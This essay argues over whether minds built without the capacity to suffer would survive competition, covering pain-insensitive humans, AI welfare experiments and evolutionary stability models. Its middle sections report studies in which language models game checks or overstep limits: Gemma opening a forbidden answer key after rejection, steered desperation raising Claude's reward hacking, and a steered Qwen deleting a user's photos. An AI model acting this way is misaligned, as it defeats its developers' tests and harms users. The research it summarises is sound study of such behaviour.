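Brand spent years treating leprosy patients in India. Leprosy deadens the nerves. Brand wrote in Christianity Today that patients often wear their fingers, hands and feet down to stumps. Most would have felt pain before they fell ill and known what it was for, but this knowledge didn't always protect them. Brand saw one man tuck his crutches under his arms and run on a dislocated ankle to get near the front of a line. The end of the leg bone broke through the skin, and Brand had to amputate below the knee.

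Brand then tried to build a substitute for pain. According to the summary of his memoir in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, he worked on computerised gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the damage would come later. The next version gave electric shocks, but patients switched them off before doing something dangerous and back on afterwards. On this account, the project ultimately failed because of the patients' behaviour.

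Sensible people could behave like this. If each ignored warning carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting injury, finishing the job will seem worth it nearly every time. But at that risk, someone who ignores ten warnings a day would have a 97% chance of at least one lasting injury within a year.

Dawkins predicted that animals would override a painless red flag, and the first version of Brand's device, which gave a painless warning, is the best evidence that humans would too. The version that used electric shocks also failed, even though the shocks were unpleasant. But patients could turn off the shocks, which people can't do with natural pain. Brand's patients therefore did not test a painless warning that they could neither ignore nor turn off.

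The treatments that did work left less to the patient's judgement. A page on Brand's methods from HRSA, a US government agency, lists a close-fitting cast and a walking splint as the most effective ways to heal ulcers on the soles of the feet. Both take pressure off the foot whether or not the patient is paying attention. Like the light beam that stops a factory press, these crude devices protect people without hurting them.

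The failure of the gloves and socks may not apply to every mind. HRSA also says that nerve damage can change how people perceive their own bodies, which makes it harder for them to follow their treatment. People may find it easier to ignore a warning about a foot that no longer feels quite like their own. An agent with a normal sense of its body but no pain might take the same warning more seriously.

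Engineers have since built better sensors. The University of Cape Town's *Smart glove to help leprosy sufferers avert injury* (2013) describes a fabric glove that senses pressure, temperature and humidity, so a patient could tell that a metal mug of tea was hot. A hospital in New Delhi was testing it. But better sensors would not have solved Brand's main problem, which was that patients carried on despite the warnings.

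### Why people can't be trusted with the switch

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that evolution made pain a warning we can't dismiss because people act on plans, and plans are often wrong. The essay takes an example from the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who imagined a creature that feels no inner conflict. If it had to cross hot desert sand to reach water, running on the sand would feel good because it was the right thing to do.

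But suppose there is no water, or the sand is hotter than the creature expected. If its feelings follow its plan, it will go on enjoying the run while its feet burn, and nothing will prompt it to reconsider. Pain comes from the feet and doesn't depend on what the creature expected. People can push through pain for a good enough reason, as they do when they get vaccinated, but it keeps giving them a reason to abandon a plan that isn't working.

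This is a good argument for feedback that comes from outside the plan and is hard to silence, but a weaker one for pain. If burning feet steadily lowered a happy creature's mood from +90 to +70, and the creature couldn't prevent this, it would also have a continuing reason to doubt its plan. The essay's objection that a pain that wasn't painful would be just another tickle applies to a signal like Tanya's tingle, but not to a twenty-point drop in pleasure.

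### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, comes closer than anyone else in the medical literature to the temperament Pearce hopes to engineer. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66, she had a hand operation that is normally very painful afterwards. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day, although the nerve block had worn off and her only painkiller since the operation was paracetamol.

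Her doctors found that she had been like this all her life. When she ate Scotch bonnet chillies, she felt only a "pleasant glow" in her mouth. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and at 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She was married with two grown-up children, and fit and active apart from her arthritis.

Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic changes. One is a common, weak version of *FAAH*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, the body's own cannabis-like chemical. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA next to that gene, in a stretch they named *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the average of four other people, and about three times as much of two related chemicals. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili,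 Habib and colleagues later investigated how disrupting *FAAH-OUT* affects *FAAH*.

She has also had many injuries. She often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed she had touched something hot. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds that she broke an arm roller-skating as a child and got no treatment until it had begun to mend at a "funny angle". Her hip was badly worn before she had it replaced at 65, and her right thumb was deformed by the time surgeons operated on it. She may have worn out these joints partly because no pain made her rest them. Her memory is also poor, and she often forgets words mid-sentence.

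Cameron's case shows that a person can live into her late sixties and raise children with very little pain, anxiety or fear, but not that such people do so as often as everyone else. Doctors discovered her condition because she was alive at 66 and needed surgery. If a child with the same genes had died in a fall or a fire, the records would probably have shown only an accident. Habib and colleagues expect that other people have her condition without knowing it, since she went undiagnosed for so long, but nobody has followed a group of them from birth.

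Her genes also seem to have effects unrelated to how she feels. Her wounds heal quickly with little scarring, and Habib and colleagues cite research in which disabling *FAAH* or raising anandamide sped up healing in animals and impaired their short-term memory. Fast healing could have made her injuries less dangerous than they would be for someone else who felt no pain. Her forgetfulness may come from the same chemistry, in which case her happiness doesn't cause it.

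She also has no hedonic floor. After her hip replacement, a single dose of morphine gave her severe nausea and two days of vomiting, which most people would count as suffering even without pain.

The weak version of *FAAH* may be more informative than Cameron's case because it is so common. It makes up 26% of copies of the gene, so if people choose partners regardless of which version they carry, about 45% of people have at least one weak copy. Studies have linked it to less anxious behaviour and less need for painkillers after surgery. If each copy had lowered fitness by 1% in every generation, the ratio of weak to normal copies would have fallen about 56-fold over 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. To make up 26% of copies today, the weak version would have had to start at about 95%.

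A steady disadvantage of that size therefore seems unlikely. The variant could still have drawbacks that its benefits offset, or it could have been harmful in some places and useful in others. It also makes carriers only somewhat calmer, so its success is weak evidence about people who have no anxiety at all.

### Are happy people winning because they are happy?

Evidence about ordinary temperaments comes from much larger numbers of people. Lyubomirsky, King and Diener (2005), in *The benefits of frequent positive affect*, combined the results of many studies and found that happy people tend to do better in marriage, friendship, income, work and health. Lyubomirsky and colleagues accept that success makes people happy, but they argue that happiness also leads to success. Their evidence includes experiments and studies that followed people over several years, as well as studies that compared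 people at a single time.

The studies that followed people over time found that happiness often comes before success. This supports the idea that happiness causes success but doesn't prove it, because people can often tell that they are about to succeed and may be happy for that reason. Suppose half the workers in a firm are heading for promotion, and 80% of that half are already happy, compared with 40% of the other half. Then 67% of the happy workers will be promoted but only 25% of the unhappy ones, even if happiness doesn't affect anyone's chances.

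An experiment can rule out this explanation by assigning good moods at random. But an experimenter can only cheer someone up for an afternoon or so, and can't change their mood set-point for forty years. A short lift in mood might also work partly because it contrasts with the person's usual mood, and a permanent lift would lack that contrast.

The explanation that Lyubomirsky and colleagues give for their results raises a further problem. As the British Psychological Society reports it, happy people can build skills and friendships, or rest, "because all is going well". On this account, a good mood is useful partly because it is usually accurate. Someone whose mood stayed high whatever happened might try new things, or rest, when they ought to be dealing with a crisis. Pearce's design avoids this problem only if the dips in an agent's happiness still track how things are going.

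The research also compares happier people with less happy ones, and nearly all of them can suffer. It therefore supports raising people's usual mood, or set-point, much more than it supports putting a floor under how bad they can feel. A cheerful person who dreads failing an exam may do well because of the cheerfulness, the dread or both.

Success is also different from fitness, since a happy, successful person may have few children. An owner might, however, copy a happy, successful emulation many times.

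### What low mood and tiredness might be for

The case for unpleasant moods rests mostly on arguments about their purpose, not on measurements of how well people do with and without them. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* discusses two of these arguments. One comes from the psychologist Robert Kurzban and his colleagues, who think mental fatigue works like a timer. Concentrating on one task means neglecting others, so the effort gradually becomes more unpleasant until a person stops and considers doing something else. In support, they note that just tasting sugar seems to restore willpower, although a taste provides no energy.

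If they are right, a worker who never tired of a task could waste days on something useless. The essay notes that people who take amphetamines sometimes end up alphabetising their bookcases when they meant to work. It also describes Jure Robič, an endurance cyclist who rode for thousands of kilometres through elaborate hallucinations and eventually died while cycling. An employer of emulations could solve much of this problem by having someone else schedule when each worker changes tasks, so the worker wouldn't need to find the work unpleasant.

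The other argument is about depression. Steven Hollon and his colleagues suggest that long depressive episodes evolved because they make people go over the past and look for mistakes. A counterexample is a person whose husband or wife has died of old age, since there may be no mistake to find. The essay's reply is that searching may still be worthwhile after something so bad, in case there was one. But weeks of misery are a slow way to search, and an agent with complete records of its decisions could review those records instead.

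Anxiety is more likely to be useful, because it concerns dangers that haven't happened yet. According to the essay, Cameron took in foster children who stole her savings. Her lack of anxiety may have made her too trusting, but plenty of anxious people also lose money to someone they trusted, so one theft doesn't prove it. If a lack of anxiety does make people too trusting, it would be a serious weakness in a competitive economy, and healing quickly wouldn't make up for it.

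However, people can apparently face danger, hardship and hard work without low spirits. In Christianity Today, Brand recalled working as a young doctor in London during the German bombing and said he had never lived among people so buoyant. He cited a figure that 60% of Londoners who lived through the bombing remember it as the happiest time of their lives. People tend to remember shared danger as better than it was, though, and the figure leaves out those who died.

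### From human brains to redesigned ones

For humans as they are now, removing pain without replacing it would be dangerous, and removing most anxiety might be risky. The same is true of the first emulations if they have simulated bodies that can be injured. But an emulation that does office work may have no body to injure. It can still lose money, its reputation or its job, and physical pain doesn't warn of those losses. Evidence about anxiety is therefore more relevant to this kind of emulation than evidence about *SCN9A*, but there is much less evidence about anxiety.

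Brand also had to attach his warnings from outside, to people who could take off the glove and whose brains gave a warning much less weight than an immediate convenience. A designer of new minds need not accept either limit. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* makes a case for pain, but allows that painful pain might be unnecessary for a superintelligent AI that could plan every movement a thousand times a second with all possible damage in mind. It says the same of emulated brains shaped by long selection to act perfectly by instinct.

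The human evidence is also too coarse to predict the outcome of close competition. In a Malthusian economy, working even 1% less well could be decisive. A doctor can see that a patient has lost a leg, but not that someone works 1% less well because she never worries.

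## Whether competing AI systems would be built to suffer

AI developers can measure differences too small for a doctor to notice. They can train two versions of a model, give both the same hundred thousand tasks and see whether one does 1% better. If a capacity to feel bad made agents even slightly more useful, competition between AI systems would probably reveal it.

### How developers and buyers select models

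In 2023, Hendrycks argued that AI systems already meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and he expected competition among companies and militaries to favour selfish ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) provides better evidence about inheritance. It traces the family trees of 2 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share and adapt models. A new model often keeps its parent's language, task and licence. When one of these changes, it tends to change in a consistent direction. This is descent with modification, but the inheritance of traits such as a licence isn't evidence that models inherit temperament.

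*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that many AI models are fixed and can't produce variants of themselves, and that models rarely combine their parameters to make offspring. Developers have to supply the variation, so the process still looks more like dog breeding than natural selection.

It is also unclear what counts as an individual. A company may run a million copies of one model, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that these copies share weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A copy that has a miserable conversation doesn't leave fewer descendants than a copy that has a pleasant one. If a model suffered in 10,000 of a million conversations and did excellent work in the rest, the developer would still have a good commercial reason to build the next model from it.

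Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expect selection to favour cognitive capacity, as measured by benchmarks. Any feelings a model had could affect its success by changing how well it works or by showing in what it writes. Most buyers don't want an assistant that expresses distress, so they would select against such expressions whether or not the model felt anything.

### Reward and punishment in a machine

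In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argued that simple reinforcement-learning programs already have a very small but nonzero moral importance, because they learn from reward and punishment in ways strikingly similar to how brains do. If sentience comes in degrees, these programs might have a little of it. He says that people who think a system is either conscious or not should still give some probability to the programs having experiences that matter. He didn't consider this a top priority in 2014, but expected it to become more important as industry used reinforcement learning more widely. If each program counted for a millionth as much as a person, a billion programs would count for as much as a thousand people.

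Even if Tomasik is right, it is hard to tell whether a program is being rewarded or punished, because adding the same amount to every reward in an endless task doesn't change the best policy. If a regulator banned negative rewards, developers could comply by adding a constant to every reward, and nobody would know whether this had made any program better off.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that the reward used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, stays outside the model. The training program uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the model need not represent it. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns inside models that might work like pleasure or pain.

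Williams describes an experiment by Han and colleagues, who trained a small language model to find its way through a maze of emoji tiles, some rewarded and some penalised. They isolated the pattern of internal activity that occurred when the model stepped on a penalised tile. Strengthening that pattern made the model less confident in its answers to factual questions and caused loops of self-doubt when it worked on maths problems. The same intervention had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, so the training seems to have used a pattern that was already there, probably learned from human writing.

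### When the pain is only described

In the simplest experiments, researchers just tell a model that it will feel pain. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) describes a game in which the model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. Its goal is to maximise points, but it is told that choosing 3 will also bring momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. A model that chooses 2 gives up a point to avoid the pain.

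*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Keeling and colleagues, in which most of the models tested avoided pain more than they sought pleasure. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure, whereas GPT-4o gave them up more readily for pleasure.

The prompt doesn't put the model into any unusual state, though. Language models are trained on many descriptions of people avoiding pain, and could make the same choices by predicting what a person would do. So these results show that models have learned how pain affects human choices, but they are very weak evidence that anything is good or bad for the model.

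### Does distress make a model work better?

Gemma, a family of open models from Google, gives a clearer example of something like distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Over eight replies, the average for the largest Gemma model rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and its worst replies included capital letters and crying emojis. More than 70% of its eight-reply conversations reached 5 or above. Google's Gemini models also became distressed, but fewer than 1% of conversations with other companies' models reached that level.

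Nobody seems to have intended Gemma's frustration. Before developers trained them to act as assistants, Gemma and two rival models were about equally prone to expressing frustration. That training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, teaching it to prefer a calm reply to a frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated replies across all their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the model did no worse on tests of maths, science and reasoning. Signs of negative emotion inside the model also fell. On this evidence, Gemma's distress was not useful, and a competitor could remove most of it with very little training.

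But distress can give a model an advantage if nobody checks how it gets its results. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rejected Gemma's answers seven times and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by quitting or opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

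Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in a stronger model. Their 2026 paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, identified internal patterns for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, strengthening the pattern for desperation raised the rate of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, from 5% to 70%. If a developer's tests only check the final answer, a model with a strong desperation pattern that cheats could score higher than a calmer model that reports failure, and the developer would select for desperation by mistake. Better tests would remove this advantage, and customers would soon notice a product that cheated.

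But desperation may not have caused Gemma's cheating. When Jhaveri and colleagues strengthened Gemma's desperation pattern directly, misbehaviour fell by 4 points, about as much as when they strengthened a random pattern. They call this weak evidence because their changes were small.

They also tried several kinds of further training. The table compares the results with the original Gemma. The middle column shows misbehaviour when each model continued the same conversations after seven rejections, and the last column shows how often it repaired a deliberately corrupted step in a maths solution.

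| Further training | Change in misbehaviour (percentage points) | Change in errors repaired (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions, with practice at finding errors | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions, with practice at finding errors | −16.3 | About the same |
| Calm solutions, without practice | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| A joyful personality | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents presenting failure in a better light | −39.1 | −22.7 |

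The joyful model also detected only 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original. Most of the improvement in behaviour was unrelated to rejection, because the retrained models also misbehaved less after neutral conversations. Only the last two kinds of training clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused, and they also damaged error correction. Perhaps whatever made Gemma react to rejection also helped it detect its mistakes. That would support the view that bad feeling, or something that works like it, is useful.

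The calm model is evidence against this, because it was less frustrated than the original and repaired more errors. Practice at finding errors mattered more than tone. The joyful model didn't get that practice, and Jhaveri and colleagues trained it only once, so its poor performance may have had little to do with joy. Pearce also doesn't propose a permanently cheerful personality, since his agents' mood would fall when things went wrong.

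Jhaveri and colleagues expect states like frustration to become more useful as models take on longer tasks. After each setback, an agent has to decide whether to keep trying, change its approach, ask for help or give up, and frustration could signal that the current approach isn't working. They recommend keeping such states within a safe range rather than making models as happy as possible. Their argument is plausible, but it is mostly about what the signal does, and an estimate of progress that involved no feeling, or a drop from delight to contentment, might serve the same purpose.

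There is little evidence that threats make models work better. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested warnings such as "people will be harmed if the analysis is inadequate". In all ten kinds of task, the warnings worsened answers more often than they improved them. They worsened answers 50.8% of the time and improved them 12.1% of the time in policy evaluation, compared with 2.3% and 0.8% in programming. These warnings threatened other people or an imaginary expert's reputation, so they are a poor test of fear for oneself. Reassurance has more effect on tone. When Soligo and colleagues added encouraging messages to three-reply conversations, Gemma's average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2.

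### Putting the state in directly

Experimenters can induce pain-related activity in a model instead of waiting for it to arise. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, compared how 25 open models processed sentences about pain and similar sentences about fear, bad news or harmless sensations. In each model they found a pattern of activity that distinguished the pain sentences from the others. They then added this pattern to a running model, a technique called steering, and asked the model to choose between two buttons.

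The model they studied most, a version of Qwen 2.5 that they had trained to stop denying it had feelings, became destructive. Given a choice between a button that would delete the user's poems and family photos and one that would turn on a lamp, it chose deletion 83% of the time. It never did so without steering, and did so only 10% of the time when steered with a pattern for sadness. It also chose to delete its own weights rather than turn on the lamp 88% of the time. It still answered factual questions as accurately as before.

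When the steered model could choose between a button that relieved its pain and one that did nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time, down from 86% without steering, whereas we would expect it to protect itself and look for relief if this pattern worked like pain in animals. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pattern disrupts the model's avoidance of harm rather than driving it to escape. A developer would have good reason to remove such a state. Ordinary mistreatment may not produce it strongly enough to matter, since the unsteered model never chose to delete the photos in 140 conversations where users insulted, dismissed or gaslit it.

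Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did find escape behavior in a model called OLMo. They gave it a tool that cleared any "adjustment" to its next reply, without telling it what the adjustment did. OLMo used the tool on about 35% of turns when they steered it with a pattern for negative states, compared with 4–5% for a positive pattern and about 7% for a random one. It didn't clearly seek out the positive pattern. The two studies used different patterns and models, which may explain why only this one found escape behavior.

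Berg and Kaiser's main experiment is more revealing about competition. They had a model read descriptions of two imaginary zones, and steered it towards a positive or negative state while it read about one of them. Then they turned off the steering and asked the model where it would go next. Five of the seven models tended to choose a zone paired with a positive state and avoid one paired with a negative state, even though the text was identical in every condition.

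In OLMo, this tendency was nearly absent before the model learned to be an assistant. It appeared mainly during preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. So ordinary product training can strengthen the link between something like feeling and choice without anyone intending it. If that link could involve suffering, developers might create suffering even if no competitor had found it useful.

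### Function and feeling

These experiments all concern function, meaning what causes a state and what the state does. Williams says that a state that worked like pleasure or pain should make an agent seek more or less of whatever caused it, and also act on the state itself, as someone with a headache takes a painkiller. OLMo's use of the reset tool comes close to this, though other models may not do the same.

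Williams adds that a pain has to be one's own. An actor can keep track of a character's agony without being in agony, and language models constantly write about characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same emotion patterns for itself, its users and people in stories. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, steering changed a model's choice by about the same amount whether the text said that the model or someone called Maya had visited the zone. The steering seems to have changed how the model rated the zone rather than given it a memory of feeling bad there.

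The pain pattern is a better candidate for a state of the model's own, because it responded when users mistreated the model and not when they were suffering themselves. But Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, confirmed this only in some of the models' earlier processing stages and found evidence against it in the later ones.

Ferrara also tested whether models could report the pattern by adding it while they worked on neutral tasks and then asking what had changed. The largest model didn't mention pain in any of 2,880 trials. Yet a simple statistical test of its internal activity could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly, and the pattern made the model delete the user's photos in at least 80% of trials. A developer who only asked the model how it felt would have missed a state that strongly affected its behaviour.

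With a little training, smaller models learned to report the state correctly every time. This doesn't show that they felt it, because training can teach a model to name a pattern without feeling anything, just as a thermostat can display "cold". *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls for evidence of states that track a system's own history and can't be explained entirely by emotion concepts from human text. That would be better evidence that the emotions belong to the system, but it would still only be evidence about function. Whether any of these functions comes with feeling depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

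### Building systems that can't suffer

If feeling turns out to be useful, developers may want to keep it without the suffering. In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) ask whether a system that had experiences but did not have to suffer could learn and control its behaviour well. They look for designs that would keep whatever advantages consciousness brings.

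If a design that prevented suffering worked as well as one that allowed it and cost no more, a competitor would gain nothing by choosing the one that allowed it. The calm version of Gemma suggests that developers can sometimes reduce distress and improve performance together. But if preventing suffering made agents slower to notice mistakes, as joyful training may have done, a rival could gain an advantage by reintroducing suffering.

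In *Artificial suffering* (2021), Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create consciousness in artificial systems or knowingly risks doing so. He wants researchers to refine the ban as they learn more. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his argument rests on a category error and is unsound as it stands.

If consciousness brings no practical benefit, a company would gain little by trying to create it. But a company might want an architecture for other reasons and get consciousness as a side effect. Obeying the ban would then mean giving up the architecture, and a rival that ignored the ban would have a better product. The word "knowingly" in the ban also gives companies a reason not to investigate their models, because a company that found worrying signs would have to stop, while one that never looked could say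 it didn't know about any risk.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes that the whole field agree to pursue designs that cannot be conscious. It identifies an early sign of possible suffering in AI agents that have to earn the money for their own computing, a small version of the economy Hanson predicted for emulations. Such an agreement would rule out happy machines as well as miserable ones. If unfeeling systems are at least as capable, as Bostrom thought they might be, companies could keep to it without losing anything. If feeling makes systems more capable, each company would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, and rules that bind all competitors would need some way to detect violations.

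Customers can see whether a model finishes its work and whether it complains, but not whether it suffers. So a company that spent money making its models incapable of suffering would find it hard to prove this to buyers, even those willing to pay extra for it. A rival could train its models to sound content and sell them for less.

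## Whether an engineered hedonic floor would last under competition

A company that left out safeguards against suffering to undercut its competitors could start an invasion, in which a rare type spreads because it is fitter than the common one. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it resists invasion once most of a population has adopted it. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) brought this idea into wide use in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, which asked why animals of the same species seldom injure each other seriously when they fight. If we treat having a hedonic floor as a strategy, we can ask whether a rare agent without one would do better than the agents that have it.

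### Keeping out a rare type

Let $\pi(A\mid B)$ be the fitness that an agent of type A gets from dealing with agents of type B. Call the type with a floor F and the type with no floor N. The floor is evolutionarily stable against N if

$$\pi(F\mid F) > \pi(N\mid F),$$

or if those two are equal and

$$\pi(F\mid N) > \pi(N\mid N).$$

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, defines evolutionary stability for strategies in general. Applied to a hedonic floor, the first comparison is between how well agents with and without a floor do against agents that have one. This decides whether floorless agents spread while they are rare, because almost everyone they deal with has a floor. How well each type does against floorless agents matters only if the first comparison is a tie.

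The result of competition can depend heavily on how the most common type of agent behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a game in which "hawks" fight over a resource and "doves" back down. Suppose agents compete in pairs for contracts worth 4 points. Agents that can feel rage fight until the other agent walks away or one of them gets hurt and loses 10 points. Agents with a floor share the contract, or walk away if the other one fights. If every agent has a floor, they average 2 points each, but the first agent with rage gets 4. Its type spreads to 40% of the population and then stops, because angry agents now meet each other so often that both types average only 1.2 points. The London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* says that real species would also do best if every member were a dove, but that selection can't keep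 them that way.

But an agent with a floor doesn't have to back down. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that animals do best to fight by harmless rituals and escalate only if an opponent does. In the contract example, an angry agent surrounded by such retaliators would average −3 points while they averaged 2, so its strategy couldn't spread. An agent can retaliate without feeling rage, so the objection that invincibly happy creatures would be easy prey assumes that they wouldn't fight back.

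The retaliators' defence could still fail, because when nobody starts fights, retaliators do no better than agents that never hit back. Agents that never hit back could then become common by chance, which would let angry agents invade.

A floor might also resist invasion but be unable to spread. Suppose two agents with floors earn 100 credits each when they work together, two without floors earn 104 each, and a mixed pair earns 98 each because their minds work so differently. When floorless agents are rare, they earn about 98 while the others earn about 100, so they die out. If they exceed a quarter of the population, however, they earn more on average and take over. Nobody has a floor at present, so in this example floors would have to reach more than three-quarters of the population by some other means, such as parental choice, before selection favored them.

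Some populations never settle on a stable mix of strategies. Maynard Smith reports a computer simulation of a game with three strategies in which the population kept cycling. If happy, anxious and vigilant agents each had an advantage over one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, suffering could repeatedly disappear and return.

### When the floor is a handicap

In the simplest case, agents without a floor multiply $1+s$ times as fast as agents with one, regardless of how common each type is. The values of $s$ in the table are invented, because nobody has measured how much a floor would slow multiplication.

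| Advantage of floorless agents ($s$) | Generations to grow from one in a million to half | Time if agents copy themselves daily | Cut in their multiplication that stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 38 years | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,390 | 3.8 years | 0.99% |
| 10% | 145 | Just under 5 months | 9.1% |

For most of this time, the invasion would be hard to notice. With a 1% advantage, floorless agents make up less than 1% of the population for about the first 930 generations, then grow from 1% to 99% in about 920 more.

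A single floorless agent would probably leave no lasting line of descendants. In a standard model of random reproduction, a lone variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of avoiding early extinction, and one with a 10% advantage has about an 18% chance. But if a hundred variants with a 1% advantage arose independently, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would last. An owner who noticed that a variant worked well could make a thousand copies of it at once, which would remove most of the risk of early extinction.

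Bostrom sees only two ways to stop a fitter type from taking over. People can prevent it from arising, or they can change the conditions so that it is no longer fitter. The second can take surprisingly little. If something cuts the multiplication of floorless agents by a fraction $c$ in every generation, they stop gaining ground once

$$(1+s)(1-c) \le 1, \qquad \text{that is, once} \qquad c \ge \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

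If floorless agents had a 1% advantage, inspectors could cancel it by finding one in a hundred of them each generation and stopping it from being copied. Taxing the agents or refitting them with floors could have the same effect. Weaker pressure would only slow their spread. With an advantage $s$ of 10% and a penalty $c$ of 5%, floorless agents still reach half the population, but in 314 generations instead of 145.

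Pressure against agents without the floor has to last as long as their advantage does and apply everywhere, so its success depends partly on who could apply it. It also favours those that inspectors can't recognise as lacking the floor. If a variant with a 10% advantage can escape detection by giving up 2% of its copies, it still gains 7.8% per generation and reaches half the population after about 184 generations.

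The size of $s$ depends on how a floor's cost affects copying. The owner of the litter robot paid 4 credits instead of 3, a third more, to motivate it without pain. If feelings made up 1% of the cost of running an agent, the floor would raise the total by about 0.33%. An owner with a fixed budget could then run 0.33% more agents without floors than with them. If floorless agents kept that advantage in every generation, they would reach half the population in about 4,150 generations, or 11 years with daily copying.

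In a subsistence economy, however, even such a small extra cost could bankrupt an agent, so $s$ could be very large. But a subsidy of a third of 1% would prevent the bankruptcy.

### When the floor makes no difference

If a floor doesn't affect fitness, both comparisons in the definition are ties and the floor is not evolutionarily stable. Selection wouldn't bring suffering back, but it also wouldn't remove suffering that returned for some other reason.

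The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations in which two types do equally well, so their proportions drift, while selection removes any third type that does worse. Agents whose feelings range from +70 to +100 and agents whose feelings range from −20 to +10 could be two such types. Wireheads, who feel equally wonderful whatever happens, would be a third. Selection would then ensure that feelings varied with events, but it wouldn't favor the happier of the first two types.

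The long-run outcome depends on how often agents lose and regain their floors. Suppose a fraction $u$ of agents with floors lose them in each generation, and a fraction $v$ of floorless agents regain them. The floorless share $x$ stops changing when losses equal gains:

$$u(1-x) = vx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{u}{u+v}.$$

Suppose that in each generation one floor in 10,000 fails and one agent in a million without a floor regains it by chance. The share of agents without a floor rises towards 99%, and gets halfway there in about 6,900 generations, or 19 years with daily copying. Accidents would probably break floors more often than they restored them, since a mechanism can usually fail in many ways but work in only a few.

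So even if Pearce is right, in HedWeb's *Objections*, that suffering isn't adaptive in itself, nearly everyone could still end up able to suffer.

His point that rational agents try to escape misery is stronger when the floor is neutral, because selection then doesn't counteract their efforts. If one floorless agent in a hundred restored its floor each generation, the floorless share would settle at about 1% instead of 99%.

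That requires agents to know that their floors are missing and to be able to restore them. An agent whose life went well could lose its floor and make a million copies of itself without ever feeling anything bad, and the copies would discover the loss only when conditions got worse. An emulation might also be unable to restore its floor if its employer controlled its software.

A floor could also sink gradually. Suppose a floor starts at +70 and moves up or down by 1 point at random each time an agent makes a copy. After 4,900 generations, a typical lineage has drifted about 70 points, and about one in six has a floor below neutral. An inspector who compared each copy only with its parent would never see a change of more than 1 point. Comparing every copy with the original design would reveal the drift.

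### When the floor is an advantage

A hedonic floor might make agents fitter. Making Gemma calmer did not worsen its performance, and an agent that feels no pain has less reason to tamper with its own warning signals. If agents without a floor multiply more slowly than agents with one, they can't spread through a population that has the floor, and nobody needs to defend the floor against them.

Some agents would still lose their floors by accident. If a fraction $u$ of floors fail in each generation and agents without floors have a selective disadvantage $s$, their share settles at roughly $u/s$. With one failure in 10,000 and a 1% disadvantage, about 1% of agents have no floor at any given time. In a population of ten billion, that is 100 million agents that can suffer.

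Even if the floor were an advantage on average, owners could still drop it for some jobs, because they can choose a different type of agent for each one. If the floor helped in 95% of jobs but dread worked better in the other 5%, competition would lead owners to fill that 5% with agents that could feel dread, and suffering would be a permanent part of the economy.

Floorless agents could also spread if circumstances changed. Lewontin's resistant RNA had an advantage only while a particular chemical was present, and the value of a floor could likewise change with conditions. If floorless agents gained a 1% advantage in every job, they would grow from 5% of the population to half in about 300 generations.

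### Where floorless agents would come from

Agents without a hedonic floor could outcompete others only if they arose in the first place, and Bostrom thinks advanced civilisations could almost eliminate the random copying errors that might produce them. Before running a copy of an emulation, they could check several times that it was identical to the original. They could encrypt the instructions of tiny self-copying machines, so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine instead of altering it. Even without such machines, they could screen embryos for unwanted mutations or reproduce by cloning.

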